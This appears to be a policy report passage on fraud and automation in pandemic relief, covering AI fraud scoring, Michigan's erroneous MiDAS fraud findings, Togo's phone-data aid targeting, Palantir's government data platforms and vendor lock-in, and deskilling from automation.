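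*Unemployment Insurance*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of unemployment benefits between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. The Department of Labor said this was probably too high, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). By May 2023, states had recovered about $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments, or roughly 1%.

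The UK's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) puts British losses at £10.9 billion, about 3% of pandemic spending, with £1.8 billion recovered. This doesn't show that Britain checked claims better, because the figure covers all pandemic spending, including business loans and protective equipment, and counts honest errors as well as fraud. The government's fraud authority also thinks the true losses are higher.

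California's unemployment office was both slow and easy to defraud. From May to July 2020, it sent an average of 24,000 claims a day to staff for manual processing, and the backlog peaked at 1.7 million in September (California Legislative Analyst's Office, *The 2022-23 Budget*, 2022). Meanwhile, criminals exploited a new federal benefit that lacked the basic safeguards of the state's regular scheme.

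The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California’s Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) describes an automatic identity check that delayed claims needlessly, because a claim could fail if the worker gave a middle initial instead of a full middle name. A review team that Pahlka co-chaired found that the state unemployment office's anti-fraud measures delayed payments to everyone and did not prevent fraud. An agency could therefore avoid some delay if it can find checks that take seconds and stop more thieves than honest people.

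### Matching, linking and scoring

The simplest check compares a claim with records the government already holds. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), which Congress created in March 2020 to oversee relief spending, tested this after the fact on a random sample from 67.5 million funded applications to two business loan programmes and the pandemic unemployment schemes. It asked the Social Security Administration whether each Social Security number was real, matched the name and date of birth, and belonged to a living person, and got the answers in days.

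From the sample, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) estimated that about $79 billion went to applications using more than 1.4 million potentially stolen or invalid numbers. Its *PRAC Issues Fraud Prevention Alert* (2025) says checks before payment could have prevented these losses. Some mismatches may be typing errors or changed surnames, while a thief with a living person's correct name, number and date of birth would pass all three questions.

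Checking payments against government records does not require AI. Miskell (2026) explains in *Statement of Renata Miskell* that the main obstacle is access to the records. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies check payments against lists of dead people, ineligible firms and invalid bank accounts. In fiscal year 2024, only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps to use all its databases, and adding a new database could take more than a year. The California State Auditor found that the state's unemployment office paid about $810 million to 45,000 claimants because it had not compared all claims with prison records.

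A second method links claims to each other. Software builds a network of applicants, bank accounts, addresses and phone numbers, connecting any two that appear on the same form. Investigators can then see when an ordinary-looking claim uses the same account as hundreds of others. The California auditor found more than 1,700 claims from a single address. *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026) describes a scheme in which over 100 applicants in 24 states filed more than 450 applications and obtained $2.6 million in loans. A shared address can also be innocent, since many people may live in one shelter or apartment block.

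Machine learning matters most for the third method, scoring. PRAC's "Fraud Prevention Engine" combines fixed rules with two kinds of model. One learns from past fraud cases and looks for similar applications, so it is best at catching old schemes. The other learns what most applications look like and flags those that differ, so it could catch new schemes. It could also flag honest people in unusual circumstances, which are common after a disaster.

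PRAC trained the engine on about 5 million applications for pandemic disaster loans. Dieffenbach says it can review 20,000 applications a second, fast enough to process all 119 million pandemic applications in PRAC's files in under two hours. But if it flagged even 5% of them, people would have almost six million cases to examine. The engine was still a proof of concept in January 2026, and Dieffenbach's statement doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

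Dieffenbach estimates that the engine would have flagged potentially tens of billions of dollars in payments for further scrutiny. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026) reported this as at least tens of billions in fraudulent claims. The difference matters because some of the flagged money would have gone to honest applicants.

### How much has AI recovered?

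The clearest result comes from the US Treasury, which uses machine learning to detect cheque fraud in near real time. Miskell says this helped the Treasury prevent and recover over $1.9 billion in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined. That total covers ordinary federal payments as well as emergency aid, and it doesn't separate the models' contribution from that of faster procedures for recovering money from banks.

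PRAC has helped recover over $500 million since 2020, but much of its work is supporting human investigators, so the whole sum can't be attributed to AI. One of its risk-scoring models flagged applications to a $91 billion pension rescue programme for review, and those reviews led to $261.9 million in recoveries.

British claims about AI are harder to interpret. In September 2025, the government announced a record year of fraud recoveries, including £186 million related to COVID-19. The BBC's *AI tool used to recover £500m lost to fraud, government says* linked the total to a new tool, the Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator. Euronews (2025) described the tool as a separate launch. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment (FRA) Accelerator* supports Euronews's account, since it describes an LLM-based tool that reads a scheme's rules and suggests how criminals might exploit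 them. That could help officials design the next relief scheme, but it would not find loans stolen in 2020. Other AI and data tools may have contributed to the recoveries.

Much of the newer American activity is record matching. Treasury screened about $3.7 trillion in federal payments in fiscal year 2026, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Press Releases*. An earlier U.S. Treasury update reported that screening 885 million payments had identified about 4,900 to dead people, or about one in 180,000, worth $99 million in total. Death records are precise enough to find such rare cases, but a model with even a small error rate would raise mostly false alarms.

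### When the system accuses honest people

Fraud is normally rare in unemployment insurance too, probably under 1% of claims in California's regular scheme. If 1% of claims were fraudulent and a system had the same error rates as the hypothetical damage classifier described earlier, about 85% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS make fraud findings and assess penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reviewed 62,784 findings that people had not appealed and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

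| How Michigan made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an initial state review, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The final error rate for computer-only findings is slightly lower, but most of those findings were still wrong.

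Part of the problem was how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over 13 weeks. If a worker earned a total of $6,500 in January and February, then lost the job and claimed benefits in March, the calculation would show $500 of wages in every week of March. The worker would appear to have lied about being unemployed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of 6,872 reversals to this practice.

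Staff had been involved in every case in that batch, so human review did not fix the problem, probably because staff relied on the same averaged wages. A better-trained model given the same figures would not have fixed it either. GAO warns more generally that bad data make AI fraud models less reliable and that the models' errors erode public trust.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so MiDAS often treated mistakes as fraud. The agency demanded roughly five times the benefits it had paid, according to reporting cited in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). It later began refunding more than $20.8 million, and the State of Michigan (2022) agreed to a further $20 million settlement over the seizure of people's property without due process. By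 March 2026, Michigan was using AI to process food aid applications, which revived concerns about MiDAS.

In December 2020, during the pandemic, California's unemployment office hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the office stopped paying them without warning the claimants. It later confirmed that 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. Those workers went without benefits for several weeks while they proved their identity.

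At most 45% of the flags were therefore correct. The true share is probably lower, because some honest people may have found new jobs or given up before proving who they were. The screening also flagged at least 6% of all honest claims. The amount of fraud it missed is unknown. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the office did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked.

The Legislative Analyst's Office says the state should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their money. Paying the 500,000 unconfirmed claims during that time would have cost up to $165 million a week, if each drew the average state benefit of about $330 a week. But the freeze withheld about $198 million a week from honest workers who had lost their jobs. A state could reduce both losses by immediately stopping payment only on the claims with the strongest evidence of fraud,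 such as hundreds sharing one bank account, and giving everyone else notice.

### Choosing recipients by phone in Togo

AI can also help a government decide whom to pay. Togo launched an emergency cash programme, Novissi, in April 2020, as lockdowns stopped many people from working. The country had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The government first used its voter register to find informal workers around the capital, Lomé, and paid about 510,000 people by mobile money.

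Togo's government then wanted to reach the rural poor, and developed a method with Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, who describe and evaluate it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). The researchers first used a model that estimates wealth from satellite images, in squares 2.4 kilometres across, to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed 8,915 phone users by phone over two weeks in September 2020 and, with their consent, linked the answers to records of their phone use. They trained a machine learning model on this data to predict poverty from phone use, and used it to score the other subscribers. The programme had enough money for the poorest 29% in those cantons.

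The researchers compared this method with others by estimating exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that each would have missed. They also simulated a national programme.

| Method of choosing recipients | Missed, rural programme | Missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
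| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Means test using a household survey | not tested | 37% |

For every 100 of the poorest phone users in the rural areas, the model reached 47 and the better geographic method reached 39. This is a useful gain, but the model still missed more than half. The rural test may also make the model look better than it is. The survey was too short to measure what people consumed, so the researchers estimated poverty from a few household characteristics. They trained the model to predict this estimate and then used the same estimate to judge all the methods.

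In the national simulation, which used a better measure of poverty, the model did slightly better than geographic methods and slightly worse than choosing farm workers. A household means test did much better than any of these, but Togo could not have carried one out during the pandemic, so the phone method was valuable mainly because it was available.

Registration excluded many people regardless of the algorithm. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Even a perfect algorithm could have paid only about 29% of eligible people. In rural areas, 33% of women had a phone, compared with 71% of men. The researchers found that the algorithm did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could test this only among households with phones.

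J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes a randomised trial of the payments in which 27,673 people got their first transfer immediately. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports that surveys found improvements in recipients' food security and mental health. The researchers did not get similar results when they tried to measure the benefits from phone data instead.

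A later study, *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. It tested similar models in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual household assets ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, but for food security it was only 0.04 to 0.17. Phone records are better at identifying people who have been poor for years than people who have just run out of food. After a flood or a sudden lockdown, a government may mainly need to find the newly hungry.

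The models also lose accuracy quickly. In Togo, using a model or phone records about 18 months old cut precision by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over geographic targeting. A government therefore needs to maintain its agreements with phone companies and keep its survey team ready between emergencies. With these arrangements in place, the method can be fast. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that a 2025 pilot in Malawi delivered aid in 3.5 months instead of nine and cut operating costs by 40%.

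### Forged documents, cloned voices and bulk claims

Criminals can use AI as well. An image generator can produce a picture of a driving licence with any name and face. A criminal might use a cloned voice to persuade a call centre to send someone's benefits to a different bank account. An LLM can fill in thousands of forms, each with its own work history and wording, so software that looks for copied text finds nothing. A thief could ask an LLM to find weaknesses in a relief scheme's published rules, much as Britain's fraud authority does with its own tool.

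These are mostly warnings so far, and well-documented cases of AI-made claims in disaster or benefit programmes are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Dieffenbach and Miskell testified to Congress about fraud and new technology in January 2026, but neither described such a case in their written statement. The best-documented pandemic frauds did not need AI. Criminals reused addresses and stolen identities, and in one British case reported by the BBC, a woman invented a company and sent its government loan to Poland.

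The lack of known AI forgeries is only weak reassurance, because an agency that accepts a good forgery will record it as genuine. AI could help fraudsters most where their old schemes were clumsy. A person filing 1,700 claims might once have reused an address to save effort, but software can now vary such details with almost no effort.

Some checks are still hard to defeat with forged documents. A forged licence does not change the name or date of birth in the Social Security Administration's records. The thief also needs a bank account to receive the money, and Treasury is introducing a check that the account is open and belongs to the payee. Demanding more photographs and documents would be a worse response, because AI makes them easier to forge and a family whose house has flooded may have lost the originals.

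### Officials and contractors

Most of these tools look for dishonest claimants, but officials and contractors can steal emergency money too. A supplier may deliver worse equipment than it promised, rival firms may agree on their bids in advance, or an official may give a contract to a friend.

Linking software could show that a winning supplier shares an address or a director with another bidder, or with the official who chose it. Dieffenbach says PRAC is only exploring how to detect collusive bidding, product substitution, public corruption and hidden relationships, which require more in-depth analysis. PRAC has more than 127,000 known or suspected pandemic fraud cases to learn from, but proven corruption cases are probably much rarer and more varied. When governments award emergency contracts without competition, as they have for some data platforms, there are also no losing bids to compare.

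Official reviews can have the same gap. Britain's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner examined purchases of protective equipment, but Caithness Business' *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) reports that the review excluded corruption and "cronyism" unless they were linked to fraud. The review's £10.9 billion estimate is therefore a poor measure of how much money officials misdirected.

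Automated payments may limit some kinds of corruption. Novissi sent money straight to people's phones, which left local officials fewer chances to take a share or favour their relatives. But automation also gives more power to whoever controls its settings. California's unemployment office accidentally removed a safeguard for four months and paid $1 billion to claimants whose identities were in doubt. A corrupt official could do the same on purpose, so someone outside the agency needs to be able to see when staff change the settings.

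## What happens when a private company runs the government's crisis data?

Other agencies besides FEMA depend on a company for software they need in an emergency. In April 2020, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hired Palantir, a data company that also works for the American military and immigration authorities, to build a platform for tracking COVID-19. England's National Health Service (NHS) later gave a group led by Palantir a much larger contract. Supporters say that no public body could have built the HHS platform in time. Critics describe a kind of capture, in which the government can no longer do without the company or fully control it.

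### HHS Protect

HHS gave Palantir two contracts for the platform, HHS Protect, within two weeks, one for $17.4 million and one for $7.5 million, without letting other companies compete. FedScoop's *HHS cites coronavirus ‘urgency’ in speedy Palantir contract awards* reports that HHS said competition would cause unacceptable delays. The department had said it would document the extent of competition for its emergency purchases, but it provided no such record for these two.

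Engineers built the first version of HHS Protect in days. By midsummer the platform held more than 4 billion pieces of data from 225 sources, according to *HHS Protect*, a Route Fifty article about an award the platform won. HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2022) lists data on laboratory results, hospital beds, medical supplies, school reopenings and stay-at-home orders. HHS wanted to stop relying on faxes and email attachments for this data.

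A platform like this first copies data from each source on a schedule, a step engineers call ingestion. Engineers then have to choose common definitions and convert the figures to them. If one hospital reports 200 beds, counting only those with staff, and another reports 300, counting every bed it owns, the total of 500 is little use to an official deciding where to send patients. HHS also gave each organisation a unique identifier, which makes it easier to spot a hospital that appears twice.

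Administrators then set access rights. In HHS Protect, they could hide a whole dataset or only certain rows and columns, and the same limits applied to any dataset made from it. A few administrators and contractors could see patients' details, while other users saw records without them. Officials could then analyse the combined data and follow it on dashboards.

None of these steps needs AI. HHS did apply machine learning models to the data to anticipate emerging risks, but Route Fifty doesn't report how well they worked.

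The platform could not ensure that the data was correct. HHS accepted what its sources sent "as is", and its automatic checks compared the cleaned data with the raw data. Those checks could catch mistakes the platform introduced, but not a wrong number a hospital had typed in.

### Hospitals change where they report

Hospitals had been sending COVID-19 data to the CDC since March 2020. In July, Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus task force coordinator, had them send it to HHS instead. The contractors Palantir and TeleTracking Technologies collected and combined the figures.

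*The Federal Government's Pandemic Information-Sharing Systems* (2021), by the watchdog group American Oversight, reports that some of the new figures contradicted those that states were publishing. A CDC source told *Science* that the data were poor and the analysis "slipshod". The source may have been biased, because the CDC had just lost the job, but the conflict with state figures was a separate warning sign. Public health experts did not consider the system stable until December, about five months after the change.

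It's hard to say how much of this was Palantir's fault. Thousands of hospitals had to learn a new way of reporting during an epidemic, which would probably have caused errors with any software. The White House chose the timing, and TeleTracking handled part of the collection. Still, it took months to get reliable hospital figures, even though the first version of the software was built in days.

### Tiberius and the vaccine rollout

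In mid-2020, HHS had Palantir build a second platform, Tiberius, to track vaccines from the factory to vaccination sites. By the following year it had 2,000 to 3,000 users, about two-thirds of them state and territory employees, according to FedScoop's *HHS renews, expands Palantir’s Tiberius contract to $31M*. The renewal raised the price of a one-year contract from nearly $17 million to $31 million.

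Some of the increase paid for more work. The first contract did not account for the programmes that delivered vaccines through pharmacies and care homes, and agencies also wanted to use Tiberius to plan booster doses and shipments abroad. But the growth also shows how dependence can develop. Once thousands of officials know a system and their data is in it, adding a task to it is easier than buying a rival's product, even a better or cheaper one.

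Tiberius had problems too. In February 2021, Politico reported that states found submitting data cumbersome and that the information was often late and sometimes contradictory, according to American Oversight. The consulting firm Deloitte's separate system for booking vaccinations, which CDC bought through contracts of nearly $16 million and $28 million, did worse. The system cancelled appointments at random and locked clinic staff out. Many states abandoned it and tried to build their own while vaccinating millions of people.

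States could drop Deloitte's system because they had other ways to book appointments. They probably had less choice about Tiberius, which the federal government used to manage the dose supply. A system's price is therefore a poor measure of how much a government depends on it.

ProPublica's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a database of federal purchases, lists $39.5 million in COVID-19 contracts with Palantir. More than a third of that was for a research database at the National Institutes of Health. The list seems to leave out Tiberius, so the full amount was probably higher.

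### Ninety-nine systems and no complete list

Palantir's platforms were supposed to bring scattered data together, but HHS still had many separate systems after the emergency ended. GAO's *COVID-19* (2024) reports that the department had no complete list of the systems it used to prepare for and respond to pandemics. The auditors counted 99 by asking its agencies. Several held the same data, and one office ran two systems that both collected COVID-19 cases, deaths and hospital admissions.

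Privacy protections were incomplete. Of the 99 systems, 68 held personal information, and 15 of those had no privacy impact assessment, which identifies risks to people's data. GAO also examined nine randomly chosen systems and found that HHS had not put all the key safeguards in place.

The audit gives some support for relying on one company. HHS had too many overlapping systems, and a single platform could reduce the duplication, though it would also make the department more dependent on the platform's supplier.

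By January 2026, HHS had carried out eight of GAO's 14 recommendations. The six still open include all four that concern listing the systems, removing duplication, and tracking costs and staff. HHS said any cost figures it produced would be too imprecise to justify the effort. But a department that doesn't know what its systems cost, or how many people it needs to run them, will struggle to judge whether to replace a supplier.

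HHS also told GAO that it had switched off HHS Protect in November 2024 and merged it into a system called DCIPHER. More than a year later, HHS had not given GAO evidence of the merger.

### England's Federated Data Platform

England also used a data platform in the pandemic. It tracked vaccinations by area, ethnicity, disability and deprivation so that local teams could reach communities with low uptake, according to Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform*. In November 2023, NHS England, which oversees the health service, awarded the contract for a permanent successor to a consortium led by Palantir. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but Powell (2026) explains in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that NHS England committed to only the first three years, starting in March 2024.

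Unlike HHS Protect, the new platform is mainly for everyday care. It helps hospitals fill operating theatres, check waiting lists and discharge patients who are ready to leave. It could also help in an emergency. One regional health chief showed a minister its live count of ambulances waiting outside a hospital.

AI is a growing but optional part of the NHS's federated data platform. Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) describes a leaked memo outlining plans for AI tools to schedule operations, sort referrals and draft discharge summaries. The referral tool had already helped sort 26,544 referrals in north-west London. Under the plans, every hospital trust and regional health board that uses the platform would also get access to LLMs.

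By the end of May 2026, 139 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, were live on the platform. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) gives these results for the platform's main tools up to the end of March.

| Tool | Trusts reporting benefits | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Operating theatre scheduling | 39 | 111,589 additional patients treated |
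| Discharge planning | 25 | 13.6% fewer days of delay for patients in hospital over a week |
| Waiting-list checks | 27 | 993,477 people removed from lists |
| Cancer care | 2 | 6.8% improvement against the 28-day diagnosis target |

The theatre, discharge and cancer figures compare hospitals before and after they began using a tool. A hospital that went from 1,000 operations a month to 1,100 would report 100 additional patients a month, even if hospitals without the tool had also increased their operations by 10% as they recovered from the pandemic. NHS England wrote in its notes on the theatre figure that "other variables have not been controlled for", as Foxglove, a group campaigning against Palantir's role, pointed out.

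Foxglove's counter-evidence has the same weakness. Foxglove found that about 30% of hospitals using the scheduling tools were doing fewer procedures than before (Adshead, 2026, *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove*), but the drop might have happened because those hospitals lost surgeons or closed a ward. A better test compares hospitals that use the platform with hospitals that don't, and *The BMJ*, a medical journal, saw internal NHS data that showed "no meaningful difference" between the two. This comparison could also mislead, because hospitals chose whether to join, and those with the weakest records may have been the keenest.

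Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee in June that many of the people removed from the waiting list are "ghost patients", who have died, had their treatment or no longer need it (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Removing them makes the list accurate, which is useful, but does not mean that anyone still on it will see a doctor sooner.

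Even the number of users is disputed. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that 29 trusts on NHS England's list of those benefiting from the platform had said, in response to freedom of information requests, that they weren't using it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting*). Definitions may explain part of the gap, because NHS England also counts back-office tools for analysing and submitting data, which hospital managers may not think of as using the platform. That explanation is less convincing for trusts such as Mersey Care, which told the Guardian it had "not yet gone live" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Palantir NHS Data Platform*).

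NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College London. The final report is due in 2029, but the government had to decide by December 2026 whether to extend the contract.

### How hard is it to leave?

Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier that would take too much money or time to replace. Preet Kaur Gill, the minister at the June hearing, denied that the NHS was locked in. The contract includes an exit plan, and the NHS owns its data and the tools built for it. It also owns the canonical data model, a standard way for every hospital to record things such as dates and procedures.

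But owning the data isn't enough to run the service without Palantir. Its software adds a map, which the company calls an ontology, of how patients, beds and appointments relate to each other. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had studied the contract, said it leaves "know-how" entirely with Palantir. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault with tools inside. Customers can take their belongings to another bank, but must leave behind some of the tools they used to build them, and may not fully understand how those tools worked.

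The trusts that gain most from the platform would also find it hardest to leave. Hennessy said that trusts that had still been using spreadsheets and paper had benefited, and agreed that they were most at risk of lock-in because they had little to go back to. The NHS has also lost data specialists to redundancy, which makes it more reliant on its suppliers' staff.

Time was the strongest constraint. The government had to give 90 days' notice if it did not want to continue after March 2027, but choosing Palantir had taken over 15 months. If ministers had waited until the December deadline to decide against continuing, they would almost certainly have had no replacement ready. To make leaving practical, they needed to start looking for another supplier about a year before that deadline.

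On 16 November 2026, the government extended Palantir's NHS contract to March 2029 and said it would then end. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that James Frith, a health minister, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology". Campaigners disagreed about the decision. Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026), while Hegarty (2026) objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have ended the deal but chose to continue it for two more years.

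The new timetable is tight. The government plans to open a tender in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months. A tender that opens in July would finish in January 2029, but one that opens in December would finish in June 2029, three months after the contract ends. Hospitals would also need time to move their data and retrain staff. Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, told MPs that replacing a supplier can take one to three years, and that improvements to the old platform would have to stop while the new one caught up. If the tender starts late, ministers could again have to decide whether to extend the contract, since its original terms allowed further one-year extensions.

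A government can still stop using a company's platform. Gill said that the government had already ended its use of Palantir for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme to house refugees. In the United States, however, CDC issued an order requiring contractors to use Palantir's software, and GAO rejected a rival AI firm's protest, as Law360's *GAO Says AI Firm Can't Protest CDC's Need For Rival Platform* reports. This doesn't mean CDC acted improperly, but it shows how an agency's choice of platform can also limit competition for later work.

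### Does the supplier influence policy?

A company could also use its position to influence government decisions. At the June hearing, Ben Coleman, another MP, raised conflicts of interest reported by the *Financial Times*. He said the health department's most senior civil servant had been an adviser to Carnall Farrar, one of Palantir's consortium partners, during the procurement. He also said a hospital chair had promoted extending Palantir's work to family doctors' records, despite a rule excluding the chair from decisions about the company. Gill replied that, as far as she understood, none of the people named had taken part in awarding the contract.

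These links give officials good reason to declare their interests and stay out of some decisions, but they are much weaker evidence that Palantir changed a policy. NHS England pressed hospitals to adopt the platform by 2028–29, but it later clarified that hospitals could keep better local tools, and officials have their own reasons for wanting every hospital on one system. In the American case, the most damaging decision was to move hospital reporting during the epidemic. American Oversight attributes that decision to the White House and does not suggest that Palantir asked for it.

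### Patients who don't trust the company

The NHS made the trust problem worse by describing its data platform incorrectly. The platform's data protection assessment indicated that only NHS staff could access a part of it that holds identifiable patient records, but outside engineers, including Palantir's, could too. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on how the NHS uses patient data, had not known this. Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that the minister, Gill, apologised but called the mistake a documentation error that did not affect the safeguards.

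Officials say they log all such access and contractors must renew it every three months. However, the team that audits this access is also part of NHS England. An outside auditor would give patients better reason to believe these assurances.

In a pandemic, governments need people to come forward for tests and vaccines, and distrust can keep them away. The CDC asked American states for personal data on the people they vaccinated. American Oversight warned that this could discourage undocumented immigrants from getting vaccinated, although officials said they would remove names before federal staff saw the data. Such assurances are harder to believe when the supplier also helps to track immigrants, even if it never misuses a health record. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, made a similar point to MPs about Palantir's military work.

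### Could a public body have built it?

The best defence of the American contracts is that HHS needed a working system within days. Its data was not in a usable form, people were dying, and a normal competition would have taken months. A public team starting from nothing would have struggled to match a company that already had the software. Public projects can also fail badly, and Scobie told MPs that an earlier national IT programme for the NHS "did not end well".

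This is a good argument for the first contract but a weaker one for later renewals. HHS's emergency rule allowed contracts of up to 12 months, which left time to plan a competition for the next stage. England chose its current supplier through an open process more than three years after the pandemic began. Gill said officials had looked for British companies with the right capability and found none.

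There seems to have been an alternative to Palantir's platform. Greater Manchester's regional health board assembled a system from separate products, so it can replace one part without losing the rest. Hennessy said the system could match anything Palantir's platform does for such a board, and it also includes records from family doctors and social care. However, it took years to build, uses some foreign components and does not run the daily work of hospitals, many of which use Palantir's platform.

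Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who also gave evidence, said Britain has the talent to build an equivalent but questioned whether it could do so quickly. A government that waits until an emergency will therefore have to buy whatever already works. To avoid this, public bodies would have to build their systems beforehand, or at least agree on definitions and test a second supplier.

### When a foreign government can withdraw the model

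AI adds another supplier to the chain. A hospital that uses an LLM through a data platform depends on both the company that runs the platform and the model's developer. The developer has to obey its own government.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It is unclear how much this disrupted public services. Any agency that had built a tool on those models would have had to do without it for almost three weeks or switch to another model, which might have handled the same records and instructions differently.

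Nine days earlier, the British Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had warned about relying on American technology companies. Its *Rewiring the state* (2026) called Palantir's role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged the government to use its option to leave the NHS contract, according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026).

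A careful agency could prepare to lose one supplier by keeping a second model ready and testing it on the same tasks in advance. The withdrawal showed that this may not be enough, because if both developers are American, one order from Washington could cut off both models. A government outside the United States would also need a model it can run on its own computers, even if that model is less capable.

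## Do governments lose the expertise they need when they automate or outsource?

A government that loses a supplier can carry on only if some of its own staff still know how to do the work. Automation and outsourcing can both erode that knowledge.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation erodes expertise. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Operators who rarely do the work get worse at it, but when they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge added that an automated plant may run well for years because its first operators learned by controlling it by hand, which their successors never did.

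Automation can also remove the junior jobs in which experts train. *Navigating Through Turbulence* (2025), about early careers in weather and climate science, warns that AI may take over routine forecasting, first-pass analysis and quality control, traditionally entry-level work. The field could then keep adding senior jobs while fewer people enter it. An agency might not notice the shortage for a decade, until its experts began to retire.

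When a government outsources work, another organisation gains the experience of doing it. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that governments learn by doing difficult work, so those that hire consultants to do it become less capable and need consultants again next time. Critics of the NHS's data contract with Palantir make a version of this argument when they complain that it leaves the know-how with the company.

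### Do people get worse after using AI?

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later group.

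The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians other than the Polish study. It points out that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

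| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that inexperienced doctors did better with AI and returned to about their old level without it, while experienced doctors hardly changed. The results make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced group, but the two studies measured different things. According to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, AI helps most with very small growths, and the Norwegian measure leaves most of those out, so doctors could have become worse at finding them without the trial detecting it.

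Similar before-and-after measurements of weather forecasters or emergency managers are hard to find. Emergency managers' skills might fade faster than those of colonoscopy specialists, because a specialist may do several examinations a day while an emergency manager may face one major disaster in ten years. But this also means emergency managers had little practice to lose, and AI could give them more through simulated disasters.

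### Do officials question the machine?

Expertise is of little use if officials accept whatever the software recommends. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for this automation bias in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

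This is good evidence against the idea that officials defer to machines simply because they are machines. However, the civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to help select families for fraud checks. They also had no backlog of real cases. In Michigan, investigators approved thousands of the computer's false fraud findings, partly because of faulty wage data.

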